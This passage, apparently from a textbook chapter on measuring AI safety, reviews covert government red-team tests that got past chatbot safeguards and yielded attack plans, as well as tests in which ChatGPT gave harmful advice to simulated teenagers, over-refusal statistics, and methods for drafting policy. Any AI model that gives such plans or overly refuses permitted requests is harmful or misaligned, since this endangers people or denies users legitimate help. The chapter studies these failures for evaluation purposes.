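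## Tests and records of systems in public use

OpenAI's least accurate forecast of GPT-5.4's misbehaviour was far too low, mostly because the simulation behind it differed from the live product. Many laboratory tests of content policies have a similar weakness, because they send requests to a model, while the public uses a product that includes other parts. Outsiders can test the product itself by opening an account. The company can also examine its records of what users asked and what the model replied.

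### How a product differs from its model

A company can change a product's behaviour without retraining the model. In one harmless case, OpenAI unknowingly rewarded its models in training for metaphors about creatures, and goblins began to appear in their answers. According to MediaPost's *Google, Microsoft, xAI To Send Models To U.S. Government For Security Review*, GPT-5.5's training had already begun when OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction to the prompt instead. Anyone testing the model without that instruction would probably have seen goblins mentioned more often than ordinary users did.

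Age settings have larger effects. In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, which is not a separate model. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, it consists of extra classifiers, prompts, settings and interface changes that OpenAI applies to any account it knows or suspects belongs to a 13- to 17-year-old. OpenAI's Model Spec also prohibits first-person sexual or violent role play for users under 18, even when it is not graphic, so the same prompt can be within policy from an adult's account and outside it from a teenager's.

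ChatGPT estimates a user's age from their stated age, account age, hours of activity, usage patterns and topics of conversation. Testers at an institute that belongs to the advocacy group Common Sense Media registered some accounts as adults and then told the chatbot they were 13. The chatbot acknowledged this, but none of the accounts switched to the teen version over many days. A tester who claims to be a minor on an adult account may therefore still be testing the adult version.

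An account's history can also affect the results. ChatGPT is supposed to alert a linked parent when a teenager seems to be in danger. The testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new parent-linked accounts, and no parent received an alert. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. With so few accounts tested, the true alert rate for new accounts could still be as high as about one in five. Even so, a test that opens a new account for every conversation would give a misleading picture of this feature.

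Products also change while people are testing them. OpenAI introduced the teen features gradually, so the institute had to confirm that its accounts had them before testing again. Without that check, some of the "after" results could have come from accounts still using the old version.

### The US government's covert tests

In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for the US Congress, secretly tested four of the most used AI products: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. It published the results on November 18 in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). After consulting experts, GAO chose two scenarios, a bombing intended to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid intended to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned two products to each scenario. It tested each product once, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable'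 attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary on the tests, reports that the investigators used individual subscriber accounts and posed as ordinary people who knew little about AI. They began with prepared prompts from published sources, which failed on all four products, and then improvised in response to the replies. They planned to stop as soon as a product gave them potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any.

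Every product's safeguards reacted at some point, by refusing, removing information or suspending an account. GAO got past them with common techniques, which it left out of the public report, and obtained a plan from each product in less than 12 hours. GAO was concerned that the products had assembled existing information in hours, when it thought this would otherwise take weeks or months.

#### Who judged the plans

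GAO's investigators judged whether the plans were feasible through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander and a director at an association of electric companies. They did not build or attack anything, and they could not verify every step because of safety and time constraints. They called a plan "viable" if a person could probably carry it out, which is a weaker claim than saying the attack would succeed. Mascaro (2026) reports in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* that the investigators also found errors during site visits, such as roads in the wrong place.

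This check is more demanding than those most judges apply in published studies. A judge model can classify a reply as looking like a plan, but it can't visit the site. The drawback is that GAO could run only four tests.

#### How the companies replied

Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can obtain harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, but said it could not verify GAO's findings. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged that work remains, and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it works to improve safety with each release. ABC News reported that all four companies told GAO they had strengthened their models and safeguards since the spring. Measuring the effect of those changes would require rerunning the same tests.

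OpenAI also reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and found that three (0.9%) fell short of its current policy, according to Brinsa. The low rate doesn't refute GAO's finding in a test where ChatGPT produced a viable attack plan. Brinsa's explanation is that nearly every answer can pass when a judge grades them one at a time, even though the conversation as a whole adds up to a plan. Another possibility is that the three bad responses supplied most of what the investigators needed. OpenAI was also grading its own product, and its current policy may differ from the one in force in the spring.

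#### What four successes can show

If every test had the same independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of four successes in a row would be $p^4$. The lowest success rate consistent with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that satisfies

$$p^4=0.05,\qquad p=0.05^{1/4}\approx 0.47$$

The true rate could therefore be a little under one half. GAO tested each product only once, so the lower limit for any single product is 5%. These limits assume the tests were a random sample of what attackers might try, but GAO picked the scenarios because they were dangerous. The tests also can't be used to rank the companies, because each product faced only one scenario and GAO did not disclose which product gave which result.

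The main finding still holds, because one success per product was enough to show that its safeguards could fail against a user with a normal account and a few hours to spare. The tests don't show how often a less persistent user would succeed, or how often anyone tries.

### Tests with simulated teenagers

Advocacy groups have run larger tests on a narrower subject, how these systems treat children. For the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake friend* (2025), researchers opened ChatGPT accounts as three invented 13-year-olds and held conversations about mental health, eating disorders and substance abuse, using a fixed list of 20 prompts for each. They then repeated their questions to collect 1,200 responses. Education Week (2025) reports that they classified 638 of these (53%) as harmful.

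The 1,200 responses came from only 60 prompts, in three lists of 20, so the researchers presumably sent each prompt about 20 times. If the responses were independent, the 53% would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way. But models usually treat the same prompt the same way each time. If they always did, there would be only 60 independent results, and the margin would be about 13 points. The true margin is somewhere in between, and it applies only to prompts like those on the lists.

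The scoring method also affects the results of these tests. PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* reports that the Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the conversations and found that ChatGPT typically warned against a risky activity and then gave detailed, personalised plans for it. A search for refusal phrases might have recorded some of those replies as refusals. The opposite error occurred in Anthropic's strict grading of Claude Fable 5.1, which counted some replies as harmful although they actively discouraged drug use.

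#### "Safety Not Found"

In November 2026 a report called "Safety Not Found" tested the protections that OpenAI had promised for children. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) attributes the report to the "Center for Countering Digital Harm". The name is probably a mistake for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which published the "Fake Friend" research that the group describes as its own.

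The group classified 41% of ChatGPT's responses to simulated children as harmful, and 82% when its testers used simple workarounds. The harmful responses included help with self-harm and disordered eating. ChatGPT also failed to notify parents in almost all cases where a child appeared to be in crisis. This is consistent with the Youth AI Safety Institute's results for new accounts.

The fall from 53% in 2025 to 41% in 2026 does not establish a 12-point improvement, because the two rates may rest on different prompts and definitions of harm. Newsroom America gives no number of responses, no scoring rule and no reply from OpenAI. The jump from 41% to 82% is more informative if the testers used the same prompts and scoring for both, since it would then show how much of the protection depends on the wording of the request. The group also has a stake in the outcome, since it campaigns against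 harmful online content and says its earlier research is helping Oregon in a lawsuit against OpenAI.

#### A test before and after a change

The Youth AI Safety Institute used the launch of ChatGPT for Teens as a natural experiment. It tested ChatGPT with teen accounts in July and early August 2026, then sent the same prompts from the same kinds of accounts after the launch on August 18, more than 4,000 prompts in total. This design resembles the one-word experiments, except that OpenAI made the change and the testers did not control what else changed with it. A model update in the same weeks would look like an effect of the teen features. Testing adult accounts on the same dates would help separate the two.

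Some protections worked, including the refusal of explicit sexual role play, but others failed, and some got worse after the launch. ChatGPT failed to refer users to crisis support in more than a quarter of the cases where the institute thought it should have. On three of the five most severe kinds of harm, it fell below the institute's 95% threshold. The institute rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. The institute receives money from philanthropy and industry, including some of the companies whose products it evaluates, but says it has full control over its results.

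A model that misses a referral leaves out something it should have included, though it may not have refused an allowed request or granted a forbidden one. Neither the attack success rate nor the over-refusal rate would count this failure. To find such omissions, testers need rules about what a reply must contain as well as what it must not.

### What developers can see

Developers publish their own test results in system cards. In the Claude Fable 5.1 system card, described earlier, the error rates with the consumer system prompt were 0.47% for harmful requests and 0.34% for benign ones. Anthropic spread its test requests over policy areas and languages regardless of their share of real traffic, so a reader can't estimate the number of failures from these rates without knowing what users ask.

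In an invented example, a product receives a million requests. Of these, 1,000 are harmful, 20,000 are harmless but on sensitive subjects, and the rest are far from any boundary. At the system card's rates, the model would produce

$$1{,}000\times0.0047\approx5\ \text{violations}$$

$$20{,}000\times0.0034=68\ \text{over-refusals}$$

The two error rates are similar, but over-refusals would be about 14 times as common because so many more people ask harmless questions. A different mix of users would change the ratio, and only the company knows the real mix.

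The choice of tests can also make a model look better than it is. In a 2024 report on generative AI, GAO noted that developers may publish benchmark results to highlight areas where their models do better than other models, and that a lack of evaluation standards makes such results hard to interpret. Test selection can also make a model look worse, as with OpenAI's usual safety test, which uses prompts that caused trouble in the past and so should produce more failures than ordinary use does.

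#### Rare events in the records

Records of real use can reveal events much too rare for an audit to find. OpenAI says ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users. If each received one reply a week and one reply in 10 million broke a rule, there would be about 100 violations a week for the company to find.

Records also show failed attempts. According to ABC News, Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model's help. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) mentions OpenAI's statement that it made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. That is roughly one for every five million weekly users. The figure counts conversations that OpenAI noticed and considered serious enough to report, so it doesn't measure how many users are dangerous or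 how often ChatGPT gave a forbidden answer.

The main weakness of these records is that a company can count only what its monitoring detects. A user who lies convincingly about the purpose of a request may get past both the model and the monitoring. Over-refusals are also easy to miss, because a user who is wrongly refused may leave, and the conversation then looks much like a correct refusal unless someone reads it. Outsiders usually can't check the company's count, because the conversations are private.

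### Comparing and combining the evidence

The published failure rates run from under 1% to 100%, largely because the tests count different things.

| Test | What counts as one try | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| GAO's covert tests, 2026 | A whole test, lasting up to 24 working hours | 100% (4 of 4) |
| OpenAI's review of ChatGPT responses, after GAO's tests | One response | 0.9% (3 of 325) |
| "Fake Friend", 2025 | One response to a simulated 13-year-old | 53% (638 of 1,200) |
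| "Safety Not Found", 2026 | One response to a simulated child | 41%, or 82% with workarounds |
| System card for Claude Fable 5.1 | One response to a harmful request, with the system prompt but without production safeguards | 0.47% |

The company's 0.47% and GAO's 100% measure different things, so the company can't use its figure to rebut GAO's, and a critic can't use GAO's result to dismiss the system card. The advocacy groups' rates depend on which prompts they chose, and a group looking for dangers to children has good reason to choose prompts it expects the product to fail on. Such prompts help find failures, but the resulting rates are a poor estimate of how many children encounter them.

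Testers using an ordinary account can't see which layer of a product acted. After GAO's tests, one company suspended the investigators' account and two others deleted parts of the chat history, but Brinsa reports that GAO could not tell whether the deletions were safeguards or errors. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI and Anthropic have given US and UK government researchers access to models, classifiers and training data. Testers with that access can find out whether the model or a classifier failed, although they may learn less about what an ordinary customer would experience.

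Covert tests could also measure how much a company's monitoring misses. Suppose auditors secretly hold 50 conversations in which the model breaks its policy, and later tell the company which accounts they used. If the company's monitoring had flagged 30 of the 50, it catches about 60% of such violations. If its records show 12 confirmed violations per million conversations, the true rate would be about

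$$\frac{12}{0.6}=20\ \text{per million}$$

With only 50 planted conversations, the share that monitoring catches could plausibly be between 46% and 74%, which puts the true rate between about 16 and 26 per million. The estimate also assumes that the auditors' conversations are as easy to spot as real ones. If auditors hide their purpose better than most users do, monitoring would catch a smaller share of their conversations than of real ones, and the corrected rate would be too high.

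## How test results are turned into rules

A company that knows its failure rate knows how often its model goes wrong, but not what to change. To find that out, it has to return to the failure cases. The work has four steps:

1. Group the cases by what they share, such as a topic, a wording or the kind of help requested.
2. Decide whether the rule or the model is at fault in each group.
3. Rewrite the rule, retrain the model, or do both.
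4. Test again with requests on both sides of the new line.

Grouping test results by topic alone works poorly, because models may refuse one kind of help on a topic and give another, as Jordan's rewritten requests showed.

To decide whether the rule or the model is at fault, the company has to compare both the rule and the model's behaviour with what it wants. If the rule matches but the behaviour doesn't, the model needs more training. If the rule doesn't match, the company should rewrite it even where the model behaves well, because later training on a bad rule could remove the good behaviour.

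The people who label the answers may disagree about whether the model failed. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), a study on Apple's research site, lists three possible causes: people misunderstand the task, the policy's wording is ambiguous, or people hold different views about what is safe. Better instructions can fix a misunderstanding and a redraft can fix ambiguous wording, but a disagreement over values remains until someone with the authority to settle it does so.

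### An invented example

Suppose a company's policy contains the rule "never output slurs". For each of four settings, testers write ten requests that ask for an answer containing a slur. They send each request 20 times, which gives 200 tries per setting.

| Setting | What the request asks for | Compliance rate | What the company wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | An insult aimed at a colleague | 8/200 = 4% | Refuse |
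| Quotation | An exact passage from a court judgment | 110/200 = 55% | Answer |
| History | How a word became an insult | 160/200 = 80% | Answer |
| Content moderation | The words in a post that break a forum's rules | 40/200 = 20% | Answer |

The model made 8 + 110 + 160 + 40 = 318 errors in 800 tries when judged by the written rule, all of them violations. Judged by what the company wants, it made 298 errors, of which 8 were violations and 290 were over-refusals. Training the model to follow the written rule perfectly would have raised the over-refusals from 290 to 600.

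The fault is therefore mainly in the rule, which ignores the difference between using a word and mentioning it. The company replaces it with four if-then rules:

- **If** the request is for text that demeans a person or group with a slur, **then** refuse, even if another rule below also applies.
- **If** the user wants an exact quotation from an existing text, **then** quote it in full.
- **If** the user asks about a slur's meaning or history, **then** answer, and write the word only where the explanation needs it.
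- **If** the user asks whether a post breaks a forum's rules, **then** name the offending words.

After retraining the model, the testers repeat the allowed requests and add a similar but forbidden request in each setting. They have already sent the forbidden requests to the old model.

| Setting | Allowed requests answered, before and after | Forbidden counterpart | Forbidden requests answered, before and after |
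|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation | 55%, 93% | "Quote" an insult the user has just made up | 6%, 21% |
| History | 80%, 97% | Tell the history so as to mock the group | 3%, 4% |
| Content moderation | 20%, 94% | Make the post more insulting | 4%, 5% |

The new rules work well for history and content moderation, but the quotation rule has opened a gap. The testers would have missed it if they had repeated only the allowed requests, which showed three large improvements. The company could close the gap by limiting the rule to published texts, but that would also stop a victim of harassment from quoting an abusive message in a complaint, so the next round of tests needs a request of that kind as well.

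### Policy maps

A real product receives far more than four kinds of request. Lam, Bigham and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Maps*, whose final version appeared in 2025, propose organising rules in three layers:

- A **case** is one request together with the model's answer.
- A **concept** is a name and a short definition that cover a group of cases, such as "medical advice". A language model checks which cases fit the definition.
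- A **policy** is an if-then rule that combines concepts. For example, if an answer contains both medical advice and an endorsement, then remove the endorsement and add the source of the advice.

A policy in the tool Policy Projector can block the answer, put a warning before it, suppress a concept in it or add one.

Lam and colleagues deliberately don't try to cover every possible request, because a complete policy, like a world map showing every centimetre, would be immediately out of date and too detailed to use. Instead, a policy designer chooses which regions matter for a particular product. The tool plots each case as a dot, with similar cases close together, so the designer can spot clusters to which no rule applies. But a kind of request that nobody has collected doesn't appear on the map, so the map still depends on the earlier search for failures.

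The tool also suggests concepts that a designer may have missed. To test this, the researchers hid 8 of the 18 categories in a labelled set of red-teaming conversations. On average, one run recovered 40.0% of the hidden categories, and three runs together recovered 72.5%.

#### What the experts did with it

Twelve people who worked on AI safety policy at Apple each spent an hour with the tool. They wrote rules for an imaginary feature that summarises emails and text messages, using 400 messages written by red-teamers and summaries written by a small Llama model. Before opening the tool, they looked for gaps in an existing list of harms, and four found none. With the tool, all twelve found gaps they had not mentioned before.

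The experts wrote 24 policies, of which 10 blocked a summary, 10 added a warning and 4 suppressed a concept. Three of the policies allowed something that a broader rule would have blocked, and two blocked something that would otherwise have been allowed. One expert wrote a policy against blocking threats, because people who receive a threat need to know about it. A rule that blocked violent content would have hidden the threat from them.

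That policy also shows how a rule's logic affects what it covers. The expert wanted it to cover messages with a threat and any one of three kinds of violent content. The version of the tool in the study could join concepts only with "and", so the finished rule applied only to messages with all three kinds. Lam and colleagues later added "or" and "not".

An if-then rule can only be as precise as the concepts it uses. When a researcher checked a sample of the tool's work by hand, 67.2% of the cases it had matched to a concept belonged there. A blocking rule with that precision would wrongly stop about one answer for every two it stopped correctly. The tool appeared to find 99.2% of the true matches, but the real figure could be a good deal lower because the researcher checked only about one in twenty of the cases it had left unmatched. Lam and colleagues offer the matches as candidates for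 people to review, where false alarms matter less.

The experts liked the tool, but they all worked for one company and may have welcomed any help with a job they otherwise did in documents and slides. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show that the tool leads to better policies.

### Drafting and testing with outside experts

Between January and April 2024, OpenAI held 19 workshops at which nine clinical mental health experts helped write rules for its models. An early account, *Policy Prototyping for LLMs* (2024), did not name the company, but *PolicyPad* (Feng, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) named it and described the workshops.

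The experts sorted example requests into categories, then drafted rules and voted on them. Realistic conversations helped most. After reading some, one expert wanted the model to ask how severe a user's dark thoughts were and how long they had lasted. But the experts spent a lot of time on the wording of labels. They also had no model that followed their draft, so they couldn't see how a rule affected its responses. One warned that a seemingly good rule "may have an unanticipated consequence you don't realize".

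Feng and colleagues built a shared editor to fix this and named the practice policy prototyping, after how designers try out rough versions of a product. A group reads some example conversations, agrees on standards for a good policy, drafts rules, and immediately tests a model with the draft in its system prompt. The group uses the results to write new rules and examples, then repeats the process.

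The researchers then compared the full editor with a simpler version in sessions with 22 experts in mental health and law. Both versions let people test the draft on a model, but only the full one had built-in examples and standards. Compared with published policies, including OpenAI's Model Spec, 40 of about 77 rules (51.9%) from the full version contained something new, versus 10 of about 55 (18.2%) from the simpler one. One new rule would have the model refer users to a lawyer once they want to share confidential information.

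New rules aren't necessarily better. Other experts rated the two sets of policies about equally on importance and on how much they agreed with them. Some of the novelty may also have come from a language model, because the full version proposed a rule whenever a group edited one of the model's answers, and the experts accepted every proposal. A model may also follow a rule in its system prompt but not learn it in training, so a company has to repeat the tests on the trained model.

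### Requests on which models disagree

Experts who draft rules one at a time can easily miss conflicts between them. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched for such conflicts automatically. (They are neither the FalseReject group nor the group that studied single words.) They reasoned that a clear policy should make the models trained on it behave alike, so a request that divides the models may point to a gap or contradiction. The search had four steps:

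1. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations.
2. Three models wrote requests that forced a choice between the two values in a pair, including versions in which the user clearly favoured one side. This produced over 410,000 usable requests, from which the researchers picked out a varied set of 300,000.
3. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered.
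4. Another copy of one of those models scored how far each answer favoured each value, from 0 (strongly against) to 6 (strongly for).

One user asks for a paragraph promising the company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely cut IT costs by 50%, with no caveats. The model must either write the paragraph as asked or give sound business advice.

For a request $x$ and a group of models $M$, the disagreement is the standard deviation of the models' scores on whichever value divides them more:

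$$D(x,M)=\max_{v\in\{v_1,v_2\}}\text{STD}\left(\{r_i^{v}\}_{i\in M}\right)$$

Here $r_i^v$ is model $i$'s score on value $v$. Suppose five models score 1, 1, 2, 5 and 5 on one value and 3, 3, 3, 4 and 3 on the other. The standard deviations are about 1.8 and 0.4, so $D$ is 1.8, which is above the researchers' threshold of 1.5. Over 220,000 of the 300,000 requests clearly divided at least two models, and over 70,000 divided most of them.

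#### Do the disagreements point to bad rules?

Zhang and colleagues compared the answers of five OpenAI models with the company's Model Spec. Three judge models checked each answer against the whole document. An answer failed if a majority classified it as a violation or as uncertain.

| Sample of 1,000 requests | At least one model fails | All five models fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.9% | 1.1% |
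| Dividing all twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| Dividing the five OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The researchers treat a failure by all five models as a sign that the policy itself is flawed, since at least one of five different answers should be acceptable. Such failures were 4.6 times as common among requests on which the OpenAI models disagreed as among random ones, but failures of every kind were more common among those requests. When at least one model failed, all five did so in 4.6% of the random requests (1.1/23.9) and 6.2% of the requests that produced disagreement (5.1/82.1). Disagreement is a good way to find requests worth reading, but it isn't possible to tell from these numbers alone whether the rules or the models caused the failures.

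Reading the requests revealed faults in the rules. The Model Spec told models to assume that users have good intentions and also to avoid enabling harm. For some risky research questions that it did not specifically restrict, answering broke the safety rules and refusing broke the rule about good intentions. In another group of cases, responses of very different quality all passed. When a user in danger asked how to make a weapon for self-defence, all five models refused to explain how to build a gun, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe. The Model Spec gave no reason to prefer the more helpful refusals.

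A search limited to disagreements between models would have missed one conflict between rules in the Model Spec. All five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues think this broke the rule on presenting views from across the range of opinion, although the refusals seem to follow the rule on factual accuracy.

The judges disagreed too, with a kappa of only 0.42. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science course without evolution or climate change. One judge accepted the model's course outline because it contained no false statements, while another thought that leaving out established science broke the rule on accuracy. The disagreement shows that OpenAI's rule doesn't settle whether an omission can be inaccurate. OpenAI has revised the Model Spec since the study, so it may have fixed some of these faults.

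### How findings return to training

Once a company has settled a rule, it can train the model on examples of it. The contrast pairs from a retest are a natural source of examples, but the company then needs new pairs for the next test.

In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) tried this with a narrow rule on politics. They wanted Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to refuse requests for propaganda and targeted manipulation but still answer factual questions about the same subjects. Training on refusals alone raised the refusal rate for the forbidden requests from 9.47% to 84.75% and cut unsafe answers on three general tests from 26.26% to 0.14%. But the model also refused 74% of XSTest's safe questions, up from 2%.

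The researchers then added contrast pairs to the training. To make each pair, they rewrote a harmful request twice, once keeping its purpose and once giving it a harmless one. They tested the result on 1,539 other pairs.

| | Without contrast pairs | With contrast pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused | 507 (32.94%) | 64 (4.16%) |
| Harmful requests not refused | 125 (8.12%) | 189 (12.28%) |

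The pairs prevented 443 over-refusals but led to 64 more missed refusals, a ratio of about seven to one. That trade-off is worthwhile if harmful requests are rare and the harm is modest, but not for a rule about weapons. The researchers made the training and test pairs in the same way, although from different sources, so the gain may be smaller for real users' requests.

#### The trouble with stock refusals

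The wording of the refusals in the training data also matters. Röttger and colleagues suspected that particular words trigger over-refusal but could not test this. Kim and Kim (2026) tested a related explanation in *Refuse without Refusal*. A typical training refusal opens with a stock apology and then gives reasons. Kim and Kim trained small open models on 256 harmful requests and ordinary instructions, varying only the form of the refusals.

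| Refusals in the training data | Safe XSTest questions answered, Llama | Safe XSTest questions answered, Mistral | Harmful requests answered, Llama | Harmful requests answered, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apology, then reasons | 39% | 49% | 2% | 0% |
| Apology only | 48% | 56% | 2% | 1% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 75% | 6% | 6% |
| Reasons that name the harmful act | 80% | 83% | 5% | 8% |

The harmful requests in the table come from one of two test sets, and the increases on the other were smaller. Removing the apology made the models much better at recognising safe questions, and naming the harmful act in the reasons helped further. Just moving the apology from the start of the refusal to the end raised Llama's rate on safe questions from 39% to 60%. Kim and Kim conclude that a stock phrase teaches a model to link refusal with surface features of a request, because the same phrase follows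 every harmful request whatever is wrong with it.

The method makes the model slightly less safe, and it also makes the model harder to test. A model trained on reasons alone may refuse a request by explaining that it is illegal and dangerous, without apologising. A judge that searches for stock refusal phrases would count that reply as compliance.

#### Limiting the answer instead of refusing the request

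*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI changed its policy on illegal activity with GPT-5. The older policy told models to refuse any request that sought, or closely resembled, advice or instructions for wrongdoing. A model therefore had to guess the user's purpose, and it could answer a neutral request but refuse a suspicious-sounding one for the same information. Under the new policy, the test is "meaningful facilitation", which is whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. For example, a model can give a general overview of how car thieves work, but not detailed instructions. If the user states a clear intention to do harm, the model should refuse even the overview.

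In training, each answer to a safety-related request receives a score from 0 to 1 for safety, $s$, and another for helpfulness, $h$. The reward is their product:

$$r=h\times s$$

Suppose that, in response to a risky question, full instructions score $h=1$ and $s=0$, a bare refusal scores $h=0.1$ and $s=1$, and a general overview scores $h=0.6$ and $s=1$. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the overview. If even an overview would be unsafe, the model can still earn a reward by explaining its refusal and suggesting an alternative.

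OpenAI trained two otherwise matching models, one with the old method and one with the new, and had people rate how each answered real ChatGPT requests about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the old one's. They found the new model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old one's in 30%. The remaining failures were also less serious. In a test on biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% for the earlier model o3, though those two models differ in many ways besides the training method.

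The change makes a boundary harder to map because a compliance rate only separates answers from refusals, while a model trained this way often gives part of what the user wants. The tester then has to judge whether that part is too much. A rule about single answers may also miss harm that builds up over a conversation, as Brinsa suggested had happened in GAO's tests. Some researchers keep the refusal boundary and try to improve the refusals themselves. *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers the model to add an explanation and a constructive alternative when it refuses.

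### Detailed rules or explained principles

A company can add a rule for every failure, or it can explain its goals and train the model to work out the details. Anthropic moved towards the second approach in January 2026. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*, the company's earlier document was a simple list of principles, such as choosing the least racist or sexist response, while the new one explains why the model should act in certain ways.

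*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the tradeoffs between giving a model clear rules and relying on its judgment. Clear rules are predictable and open to inspection. They make violations easier to identify and the model harder to manipulate, and they don't depend on the model's good sense. But nobody can foresee every situation, and a model that follows a rule rigidly may defeat the rule's purpose. Judgment adapts better to new situations, but is harder for outsiders to predict and evaluate.

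Askell and colleagues argue that a narrow rule can change a model's behaviour well beyond its subject. If Anthropic trained Claude always to recommend professional help to users in emotional conversations, even when this did not help them, Claude might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the user. They therefore prefer judgment in most cases and reserve fixed prohibitions for cases where errors would be severe, the model's judgment may be unreliable, or flexibility would invite manipulation.

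The training experiments give this view some support. Kim and Kim's models distinguished safe from harmful requests best when the refusals explained what was wrong with the particular request. However, their experiment changed the sample answers, not the policy, and did not compare detailed rules with broad principles.

Rules help testers because a tester has to know whether the policy allows a probe before sending it, and a broad principle may not settle that. The judges in the stress test read the same document and still often disagreed about what it required. One of the Apple experts said that if-then rules make the discussion "so objective". But a rule about "severe family conditions", one of the concepts the group invented, still leaves a lot to interpretation.

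In practice, a policy can combine rules and principles. In the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany observes that many parts of the constitution are broad principles, but that it also contains definitions, examples, ranked priorities and fixed limits. Anthropic also has a separate usage policy with specific prohibitions. It is reasonable to write firm rules for the gravest harms and principles, with reasons, for the rest, and to record a decision on each hard case that testing uncovers. Testers can then use those decisions as labels, which a principle alone doesn't supply.

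### Meta's chatbot standards

Detailed rules can also be badly wrong. In August 2025 Horwitz, a Reuters journalist, reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it. It allowed chatbots to hold romantic or sensual conversations with children.

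The Wall Street Journal had already reported that Meta's chatbots flirted with teenagers. An outsider couldn't have known from the chatbots' behaviour alone whether the models were breaking Meta's rules or following them. The document showed that the rules were at least partly at fault, so training the models to follow them more closely would not have solved the problem.

After Reuters asked about the document, Meta confirmed that it was authentic and removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic role play with children. A spokesman called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". Meta did not revise other passages that Reuters had raised. The standards banned hate speech but made an exception for statements that demean people because of a protected characteristic, which allowed much of what the ban was meant to prevent. They gave an argument that Black people are less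 intelligent as an example of an acceptable response.

In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (2025), US senator Hawley then demanded every draft and version of the standards, along with Meta's refusal policies and its lists of known gaps. By late September, the news site Business Insider had obtained revised guidelines. Engadget's *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots* reports that contractors were now using them to train the chatbots. According to TechBriefly (2025), the guidelines bar any content that "enables, encourages, or endorses" child sexual abuse. They also forbid romantic role play if the user is a minor or asks the chatbot to play one, and they forbid giving minors advice about intimacy.

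The written rules clearly changed, but the chatbots' behavior may not have. Two of the new prohibitions depend on knowing the user's age, which has proved difficult for ChatGPT's age checks. Testers would also need to check that the chatbots still answer allowed questions, such as a teenager's question about how to report abuse, which a model could mistake for a request for advice about intimacy. Outsiders could not fully compare the old and new standards because Meta declined to give Reuters the updated document and, as The Decoder noted, had not published it. Willison (2025), a software developer, understood why Meta had kept the original confidential but found it frustrating, because such documents are some of the best available evidence of how a company expects its models to behave.

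## Whether to publish failure cases

Testers have to decide whether to publish the full text of the failure cases they collect. Publishing it lets others check exactly what the model did. But the text may also teach readers how to get past a safeguard, or contain an answer the model should never have written.

The risk in publishing a failure case can come from either the request or the answer. If a plain request draws an insult, the answer is the offensive part, and the request reveals little. If an unusual wording gets past the safeguards on many subjects, someone could reuse the request. Over-refusals rarely carry either risk, because a harmless request followed by a refusal gives an attacker almost nothing to work with, so the dispute is mostly about violations.

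### What six studies released

| Study | Released or promised | Held back | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ganguli and colleagues, 2022 | All 38,961 attacks, with ratings | Text that looked like personal information | More benefit to research than potential harm |
| Samvelyan and colleagues, 2024 | The method, the judges' instructions and sample attacks | Instructions for the attacking model | To guard against misuse |
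| Jordan, 2026 | Requests, the verdict on each reply, and code | Models' replies to the harmful test sets | None in the ethics statement |
| Feffer and colleagues, 2026 | The method, the wording of the instructions and shortened examples | The full attacks and replies, except on request | Some replies contained usable harmful content |
| Wan and colleagues, 2026 | Replies, judges' verdicts and human labels, with a content warning | Altered model weights | To let others reproduce the results |
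| GAO, 2026 | Results for four products, labelled A to D | Which product gave which result, and how GAO got past the safeguards | None in the public summary |

The table's reason for Rainbow Teaming, the grid search by Samvelyan and colleagues, comes from Feffer and colleagues, who cite it as a case of deliberate non-release. Publishing sample attacks but withholding the instructions for writing them can make sense, because each sample is only one attack, while the instructions could help someone produce hundreds. Samvelyan and colleagues also argue that their method is unlikely to attract people who mean harm, because it needs a lot of computing power and is poor at finding an attack for one specific purpose. The computing requirement will become less of a barrier as computing gets cheaper.

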